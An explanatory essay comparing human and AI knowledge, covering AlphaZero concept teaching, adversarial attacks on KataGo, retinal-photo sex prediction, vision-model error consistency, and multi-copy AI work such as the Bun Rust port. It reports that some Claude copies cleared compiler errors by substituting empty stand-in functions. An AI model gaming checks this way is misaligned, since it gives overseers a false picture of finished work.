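AlphaZero's understanding of chess overlaps a good deal with human understanding. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that human games lack.

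They represented a concept as a list of numbers $v$, one for each unit in a layer of the network. AlphaZero's search provided the examples, because it compares the line of play it chooses with lines it rejects. The method looks for a $v$ that gives the chosen line a higher score at every step $t$:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the layer's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The method also sets as many entries of $v$ to zero as it can. For example, if a layer had only three units, with activity (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) in the chosen line and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) in the rejected one, then $v$ = (1, 0, 0) would separate the two lines, scoring them 0.9 and 0.3. The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

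Most of the candidates were useless or familiar, so they had to pass two tests. One tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. Before training, this student had to choose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's puzzles. After training on some of the puzzles, it had to improve on others it hadn't seen. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so general practice doesn't explain the gain. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

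The novelty test compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. The researchers ran both sets through the network and checked which set's patterns of activity could better reconstruct $v$. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27 percent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. Passing the test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than those particular human games, but not that no person had ever thought of it.

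In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That exchange is normally bad, and it would lose here without the pawn move. Players already knew the idea of provoking a weakness, but they didn't know it could be used this way.

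Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each tried 12 or 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent).

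Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but by the usual formula, those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the result is less certain than it appears. The study also had no comparison group that worked on unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may have learned partly to expect strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge, although players at this level look for such moves anyway. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

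### Gaps in both directions

KataGo lacked something that amateurs know, while AlphaZero used ideas that world champions had missed. So although both programs play better than people, neither one's knowledge ranks simply above ours. But the chess study suggests that some of the difference is temporary, since people can learn part of what AlphaZero learned. The two findings come from different programs and games, and neither study tested whether the same program has both kinds of gap.

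Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records, and the champions learned from a few solved puzzles. KataGo, by contrast, trained on many ring positions and still failed on new variants. The comparison is unfair to KataGo, though, because an adversary was searching for variants that would defeat it, and nobody did the same to the champions.

People may have exploitable blind spots too. An adversary that could play millions of games against an amateur who never learned from defeat would probably find some. KataGo's ring weakness also wasn't easy to find through ordinary play. The program was in public use for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited it.

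Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could never take over partway through and, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately do much better. A program can fail this standard even if people have blind spots of their own. KataGo fails it because amateurs can escape these attacks almost every time. Its weakness to the ring is therefore a real difference from people, but this doesn't show that people are harder to exploit overall. People can even become vulnerable to new attacks as they improve. Some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already lost, which happens to protect them from certain attacks, and they stop doing this as they get better.

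Language models learn from text written by many people, which contains a far wider range of behaviour than one program's games against itself. If self-play caused KataGo's weakness, that weakness gives little reason to expect a similar one in language models. Reinforcement learning may strengthen that reason somewhat, because the model then learns from its own attempts. Language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them, as Tseng and colleagues note, but these failures may have a different cause.

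The chess result is just as hard to transfer to language models. Schut and colleagues could extract concepts from AlphaZero because its search had separated good lines of play from bad ones, and they could check the grandmasters' answers against a program that plays better than any human. When a language model writes an essay or gives legal advice, there is usually no such search and no reliable way to check the answers, so anyone trying to teach its ideas to people would find it much harder to tell a new idea from a mistake.

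## Image recognition: do larger networks see more as people do?

The champions in the chess study learned ideas that a program had found before any person did. A program has also made such a discovery in medicine. Eye specialists look for disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2017, researchers at Google reported that a neural network could tell from such a photograph whether the patient was a man or a woman, which the specialists could not do.

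### Sex from a retinal photograph

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on new patients from two sources. The networks predicted sex with an area under the curve of 0.97 on both. This means a randomly chosen man's photograph had a 97% chance of getting a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, compared with 50% for guessing.

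Other groups soon repeated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues used an automated tool that requires no programming in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). Their network correctly classified 86.5 percent of the photographs from its original source and 78.6 percent from a London eye hospital. Betzler, Yang and colleagues used photographs of Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (2021). Munk, Kurmann and colleagues studied a mixed group of hospital patients in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021). Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used the smallest training set in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), where they tried to find out which features the networks relied on.

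| Study | Photographs | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1.8 million for training | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 174,000 for training | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 138,000 for training | 0.87 per photograph, 0.94 per person |
| Munk and colleagues | 136,000 in all | 0.80 |
| Delavari and colleagues | 3,300 for training | 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets |

More photographs probably help, since the largest set gave the best score and the smallest the worst. But the three studies in the middle had similar amounts of data and very different scores, so the patients and the quality of the photographs must matter a good deal too.

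It is still unclear which features the networks use. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that influenced the answer, and for sex the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they came from smaller networks than the ones that produced the 0.97. Betzler and colleagues tested the idea on 649 photographs that didn't show the disc, and the area under the curve fell to 0.69. Korot and colleagues' network was right 69 percent of the time when disease affected the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, and 85 percent of the time when it didn't. The disc and the fovea probably both contribute.

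Delavari and colleagues turned what they saw in such maps into 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. Men had a darker area around the optic disc and, by four measures, more extensive blood vessels. Each difference is small. The men's vessel networks averaged 349 junctions and the women's 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each group. If we assume a normal distribution, someone shown one man's photograph and one woman's who always picked the one with more junctions as the man's would be right about 58 percent of the time.

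The researchers then taught the five cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, a participant saw one man's and one woman's retinal photograph and had to choose the man's. Both groups began at about 52 percent correct, no better than guessing, and reached 66 percent after roughly 15 minutes of instruction and practice. The area under the curve measures accuracy on this same task, so the trained participants (0.66) did about as well as the network the cues came from (0.73), although on different photographs. No group practised without instruction, so some of the gain may have come from the 50 practice trials with feedback and not from the cues.

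They were still far below 97 percent. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, concludes in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that there must be other differences that have not yet been discovered. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still calls the specific features elusive.

The specialists' original failure is weaker evidence about human eyesight than it first appears, because nobody had ever had a reason to learn the task, while the network was given the right answer for every training photograph. Such training also seems to matter more than general ability. *LMOD+* (2025) tested general models that accept both pictures and text, including three versions of LLaVA with about 7 billion parameters each. They guessed sex from eye images with 50 to 51 percent accuracy. Poplin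 and colleagues' network had only 22 million parameters. Much larger general models might do better, but in this comparison the training task mattered far more than size.

### Which mistakes people and networks share

People and networks can both correctly identify most pictures, such as photographs of dogs and chairs, so comparing their mistakes is more informative than comparing their scores. Two observers who are each 90 percent accurate may fail on the same difficult pictures or on completely different ones.

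Researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied to networks and people under the name error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. For two observers who are each 90 percent accurate, both are right by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of images and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so $p_e$ is 0.82. If they agree on 88 percent, kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. On 100 images, each observer makes ten errors, and they share four of them, compared with the one expected by chance.

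Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, relate kappa to the probability that one observer copies the other. In the simplest case, where both observers are equally accurate, the two numbers are the same, so a kappa of 0.33 is what we would see if one observer copied a third of the other's responses and answered the rest independently. They also point out that researchers used to report kappa without a margin of error. In this example, testing on 100 images would give a 95 percent interval from roughly 0 to 0.7. They conclude that the difference between people and machines is real, but that many reported differences between networks could be due to chance.

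A more accurate network can easily have a lower kappa. Suppose a person gets 10 of 100 images wrong, and we compare them with two networks.

| | Errors | Errors shared with the person | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 20 | 6 | 82% | 0.31 |
| Larger network | 5 | 1 | 87% | 0.07 |

The larger network is more accurate than the person and agrees with them more often than a smaller network does, but it no longer makes most of the mistakes they make.

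Kappa has two other limitations. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that it only records whether each answer was right, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that labels it an aeroplane count as agreeing. Kappa is also low whenever the two observers' accuracy differs greatly. If one is 95 percent accurate and the other 60 percent, kappa can't exceed 0.15, even if the less accurate observer gets every image wrong that the other does. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency in earlier comparisons of people and networks to this effect.

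### People and networks on distorted images

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues began comparing how well people and networks recognise pictures distorted by noise, reduced contrast and similar changes. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on it but did badly on other kinds. In 2020, the researchers found that networks with better scores on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were no closer to people in their errors. In 2021, they found that networks trained on far larger image collections matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the distortions. In many cases these networks' errors were also more like people's, though a clear gap remained.

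That gap remains. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced new distortions because the web images used to train networks already contain many of the older ones. Kappa between models and people was between 0.15 and 0.45. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people's errors matched other people's more closely than almost any model's did, and people's accuracy varied less across kinds of distortion. If a distortion affects a model more than it affects people, the model probably relies on a feature that the distortion destroys. If it affects the model less, the model probably uses something people ignore.

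Larger training sets have mostly removed the difference in accuracy between networks and people, but have only reduced the difference in the errors they make. The 2021 comparison doesn't show that the amount of data alone caused the improvement, because the networks differed in other ways too.

### Shape and texture

Networks may make different errors from people partly because they rely more on texture. In a 2019 study, Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while ResNet-50, a standard network, usually classified the picture as "elephant".

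The usual score is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

$N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture. People scored about 96 percent and ResNet-50 about 22 percent. In 2023, a team at Google led by Mostafa Dehghani trained a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters on about 4 billion images. Its best version scored 87 percent, which was much closer to the human score and the highest of any network at the time.

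Changing how a network is trained can also make it rely more on shape, as people do. In the 2019 study, the researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias to about 81 percent, with no increase in parameters. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that ordinary networks still prefer texture in a small-scale test, and that using language to guide their training shifts them towards shape. Some of the very large transformer's score may therefore come from its training data.

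The shape bias score can mislead because it leaves out every answer that matches neither object. Suppose one network names the shape in 300 of 1,000 pictures, the texture in 100 and something else in 600. Its shape bias is 75 percent. Another network that names the shape in 600 and the texture in 300 has a shape bias of only 67 percent, although it recognises twice as many shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows that some of the pictures contain outlines from the object that was supposed to supply only the texture, so an answer counted as "texture" may be a response to shape.

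### Predicting the activity of visual cortex

A network could make human-like choices without processing images as a brain does. To compare the processing, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network while recording from the monkey's neurons. They use some of the pictures to fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's internal activity, then check the predictions on the rest. Many of these studies look at inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects.

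For about a decade, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted these neurons better. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Drew Linsley and colleagues found that this had stopped. Across three experiments, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons' responses less accurately. Recordings that mapped which parts of a picture drove the neurons showed that the networks relied on different features, and the mismatch grew as the networks became more accurate. The same group's *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) describes the overall trend as a plateau that in some cases becomes a decline.

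These comparisons used networks that differed in many ways at once, so they can't show what scale does by itself. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf ran a more controlled test in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). They trained more than 600 models, systematically varying size and data, and compared them with primates' neurons and behaviour. Across different designs and training datasets, larger models made choices more like those of primates, but their predictions of neurons' activity stopped improving. Gokce and Schrimpf concluded that scale alone might be enough to match behaviour in basic object recognition, but that with current designs and data it would not give better models of the visual brain.

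Neither a plateau nor a decline supports the idea that networks will keep becoming more brain-like as they grow. Both results can also be true. Within a controlled series, extra size may stop helping, while in the wider field developers also change the data and training methods in ways that raise accuracy and make the networks less like the brain.

Behaviour can also improve while neural prediction stalls. A small network fails at so many pictures that it can't share a primate's pattern of easy and difficult ones, and making it larger fixes that whatever features it uses. Predicting a neuron's responses is a stricter test because it depends on those features. For example, if a neuron responds to round objects, a modest network that relies on roundness might predict it well, while a larger one that also uses fine details of fur and background might name more objects correctly but predict the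 neuron less well. The larger network's shape bias could be higher or lower, because that score depends only on its choices when shape and texture disagree.

### Do large models converge on one representation?

Networks may become more like one another even if they don't become more like brains. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that describes its internal activity when it processes that input. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that these representations converge as models scale and improve, even between models of images and models of text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They argued that photographs and sentences both come from the same world, so a model that learns either one well enough should recover the same underlying structure. They also argued that fewer representations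 work for many tasks than for one, which leaves more general models with fewer ways to differ.

Huh and colleagues' main test used pictures with captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in a vision model, meaning the pictures with the most similar representations. They then found the nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model and counted how many items were on both lists. If each list has ten items and three of them match, the overlap is 0.3. Better language models had more overlap with vision models, which supports the hypothesis. But the highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left it open whether this meant strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement. Some difference is expected because a caption leaves out much of what the senses add to a word's meaning.

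If brains also represent the structure of the world, the hypothesis implies that models should resemble them more closely as they become larger and more capable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviewed brain-imaging studies of language models and found that the evidence broadly supports this. This contrasts with the plateau in vision, but the two sets of studies use different recordings and models, so we can't conclude that language models are more brain-like than vision models.

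The most serious technical criticism is that larger models can appear more similar by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) showed that both model size and the way researchers choose layers can inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the larger models have 16 times as many chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded and used the similarity that remained as a baseline.

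With the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of representations no longer increased much with scale, but overlap between neighbours still did. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the models become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close. For example, two models may both place a wolf closest to a dog, followed by a cat and then a car, but the distances could be 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 2 and 50 in the other.

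*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from this work that spurious correlations, which become more numerous as models grow, may produce part of the apparent convergence. That is a fair objection to the original scores, but it doesn't explain why neighbour overlap still increases after the correction. The evidence better fits the paper's more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models may come to share a statistical picture of whatever produces their data, which need not be a single true picture of reality.

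The correction is itself disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that applying it to the best match over all layers can remove a trend, so the wider trend may still exist. In their view, Huh and colleagues claimed a very strong kind of agreement on evidence of a weak one, and whether the strong kind exists remains open.

Even if models are becoming more alike, that wouldn't show that they are becoming more like people. Models trained on similar images by similar methods could all learn to use features that people don't, and language models also share many errors.

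### Training towards human judgments

A different training objective might make networks see more as people do, even if scale doesn't reliably do so. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2023 that a network's size and design made almost no difference to how well it matched people's judgments of similarity, while its training data and objective mattered much more.

They then tried to change those judgments directly, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a 2024 preprint published in *Nature* in 2025. Their human data came from a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Shown a beagle, a poodle and a lorry, nearly everyone picks the lorry. The researchers argued that people organise what they know in levels, from fine distinctions such as breeds of dog to broad ones such as living and non-living things, and that networks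 don't capture all of these levels.

The researchers first trained a "teacher" network to imitate the human choices. They then used it to generate choices of the same kind for many more pictures, and used these to adjust other networks that had already completed their normal training. The adjusted networks matched people's choices better on a range of similarity tasks, including new ones at several levels of abstraction. Their uncertainty was also closer to people's.

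Some of this is unsurprising, because the networks practised something very close to what the researchers tested. More interestingly, they also generalised better and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images, for which they had no human judgments to imitate. Linsley and colleagues had found something similar in 2023, when networks they trained to use the parts of a picture that people find important became better at predicting how neurons respond. In both cases, changing the objective achieved what more scale had not, although the networks had already been trained at large scale, and that training probably provided much of what the new objective reorganised.

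This kind of training depends on people making useful judgments for the network to imitate. It would not have taught a network to recognise a person's sex from a retinal photograph, because the ophthalmologists who might have provided the examples were guessing.

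## Many copies of one model working together

Networks that learn from similar pictures share some of their errors, and copies of one language model share all of their parameters. A company can run as many copies as it has chips for. Running more copies isn't scaling in the sense used here, because it doesn't change the parameters, but it is an increasingly common way to get more out of a model. In May 2026, an engineer at Anthropic used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to rewrite a large program in 11 days.

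### The Bun port

The program is Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript software, which people download more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to free memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes, and the compiler for another language, Rust, would have rejected many of them. Sumner describes the move to Rust in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it. For much of the work he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product.

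He first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust. This produced a guide for every copy to follow. A second document listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He then tried the process on three files. According to Anthropic, one copy translated these files using the guide, another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third used the differences to write new rules. The trial exposed two serious faults before they could spread to all 1,448 files.

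The port ran as about 50 automated workflows. In a typical one, one copy wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to another component to close later, but freed the block at once. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the program would keep using the memory after freeing it, and then free it a second time.

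The first full run failed after about two minutes because copies in the same folder were undoing one another's work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and later divided the copies among four folders, with 16 in each. When they had translated every file, none of the code worked. After a further reorganisation of the code, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and a workflow divided these among the 64 copies. Some copies removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the copies stopped using stand-ins within a few hours.

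The last stage was Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it needed no changes to test the Rust version. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

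The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, or about 680 for each line of code in the final change. A line of code is usually 10 or 20 tokens long, so nearly all of this writing was reasoning, reviews and code that other copies later replaced.

The port also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, one kind of check always runs the code inside it. The Rust version is left out of the finished program, so in one place a necessary step never ran. The copy that wrote this line and the copies that reviewed it all missed the error. Human reviewers might have missed it too, but reviewers with the same parameters as the author are especially likely to share its blind spots.

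The result is widely used. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

### What the engineer and the old code supplied

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep Bun's structure, so his team would still recognise the code. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows and read their output. When he saw a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running and compared much of the Rust with the Zig himself.

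The project was also unusually well suited to many copies. Anthropic points out that such work splits into thousands of separate files, that the old program serves as an exact specification, and that the tests determine whether each piece is correct. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating it requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will go.

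Such a project is possible without an existing test suite. Mike Krieger, also at Anthropic, moved a program from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions, and treated any difference in the output as a fault. But this relied on the old program for the right answers, and someone writing a new program has no earlier version to compare it with.

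### Many attempts and a way to check them

Copies can also all attempt the same task. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a success rate of 10 percent, 20 attempts all fail with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so coverage is 88 percent. But this leaves the user with 20 answers, of which about two are right on average. Anyone who picks one at random is back to a 10 percent chance. Choosing the most common answer may be worse still, because if 30 percent of attempts make the same mistake, that mistake will usually win. The 88 percent is only useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running tests or checking a proof. (Coverage also differs from reliability, which requires every attempt to succeed.)

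In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured coverage on several kinds of task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each fault, it fixed 56 percent at least once. The best system of the time fixed 43 percent in a single attempt, so a weaker model with many attempts and a good checker fixed more.

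If every fault had been equally hard, coverage would have risen much faster. At 15.9 percent per attempt, 20 attempts would already give 97 percent. The faults clearly varied in difficulty, and the 44 percent that the model never fixed must mostly have had success rates below 1 percent. Variation of this kind can also explain a pattern that Brown and colleagues often found, in which coverage rises by a similar amount each time the number of attempts is multiplied by ten. Take four invented problems with success rates of 50, 5, 0.5 and 0.05 percent:

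| Attempts at each problem | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 85% |

Each tenfold increase mostly deals with one more problem, so progress is steady but increasingly expensive.

### Shared mistakes

When no checker exists, many copies of a model can vote on the answer. Voting works well for people who make different mistakes, but copies of a model have the same knowledge and tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each copy has an 85 percent chance of being right on half of all questions and a 15 percent chance on the other half, and that all the copies that miss a question give the same wrong answer. One copy scores 50 percent overall. A majority vote of 1,000 copies gets practically all of the first half right and practically all of the second half wrong, so it also scores 50 percent. With a checker, 20 attempts would be enough to find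 a right answer to about 96 percent of the questions in the harder half.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent judgments. If $n$ judges are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the share who are right has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. If every pair of judges has errors correlated at $r$, the variance is larger by a factor of $1 + (n-1)r$, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. The judges are therefore worth only

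$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. In the example above, the errors correlate at 0.49. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 copies count as 1,000 / 500.5, or about two. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, a limit that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) sets out. Judges whose errors correlated at only 0.1 could be worth up to ten.

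Several groups have measured $r$ for language models that judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at $r = 0.39$, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Together they scored 72.0 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have scored about 94 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

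Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number rose only to 2.7 on sentences where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and it was 2.0 on a different task with definite answers. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This estimate is less certain than the result for models because it comes from drawing answers at random from the pooled human labels, not from real panels of ten.

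The nine models came from different companies, and copies of one model should be more alike. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges. Kohli found a much smaller difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, and the models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different developers. Thirteen judges in *RoPoLL* (2026) had correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, so no number of such judges could be worth more than about two independent ones. Using models from several companies may help, but apparently not much.

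*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models converge in their errors as they improve. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often if they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same basic design. The paper also mentions a milder explanation, that better models may prefer wrong options that are closer to being right.

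Similarity is harder to measure when a question has no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, it reported that the answers fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, analysed the answers in several ways and found no such split. They also objected to using answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, because two metaphors about time will always have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the effect is real. There is much stronger evidence that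 models make the same errors than that they give similar answers to open-ended requests.

### One agent or several at equal cost

A team may still do better than one agent if its members divide the work or correct one another. A fair comparison gives both sides the same total computing power, since a team of four would otherwise have four times as much. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. The single agent got more rounds of work than each team member so that the totals matched.

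| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching websites | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in a game | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the change in performance was −0.3 percent. Teams helped with financial analysis because the work splits naturally into parts. One agent could read the news and regulations, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. Crafting an item takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another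 checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. The messages between agents used up effort that a single agent would have spent on the task.

Kim and colleagues matched rounds of work, but by another of their measures the teams still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many resources. A lack of resources is therefore unlikely to explain the teams' losses, while extra computing power may explain some of their gain in finance. They also estimate that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold is rough, since the formula behind it explains only 37 percent of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. It also fails to fit command-line tasks, which gained almost nothing from teams even though single agents did badly on them. The models tested date from 2025 or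 earlier.

Other comparisons mostly favour the single agent too. *PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single model could also take several attempts or had a matched budget. The teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts, when both could write the same number of reasoning tokens. The paper attributes this to teams communicating through summaries, which can't contain more information about the answer than the text they summarise and usually contain less. A single agent still has the full text.

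*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Sumner's team of 64 copies was far larger, but the copies seldom had to negotiate. They took separate files or errors from a list, followed the same written rules, and relied on the compiler and tests to show where their work didn't fit together.

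All of these teams worked within a structure that people had designed, so the results don't show how agents would coordinate without one.

### Hinton on pooling what copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks digital systems have a deep advantage over brains because they can be copied. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he distinguishes two kinds of computation. Some systems, such as brains, learn to exploit the quirks of their own hardware. He calls this computation mortal because what such a system learns is useless on any other hardware and is lost when its own hardware dies. Another system can acquire that knowledge only by learning to imitate the first one's outputs, a slow process that is roughly what education is. A digital model's parameters, by contrast, work equally well on any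 suitable chip.

Digital copies can learn from different data and combine the results. Each copy computes changes to its parameters, and then all the copies apply the average change. If a parameter is 1.00 and one copy would raise it by 0.20 while another would lower it by 0.04, both set it to 1.08. According to the interview transcript in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits. By comparison, a long book contains about a million bits, at roughly 10 bits per word.

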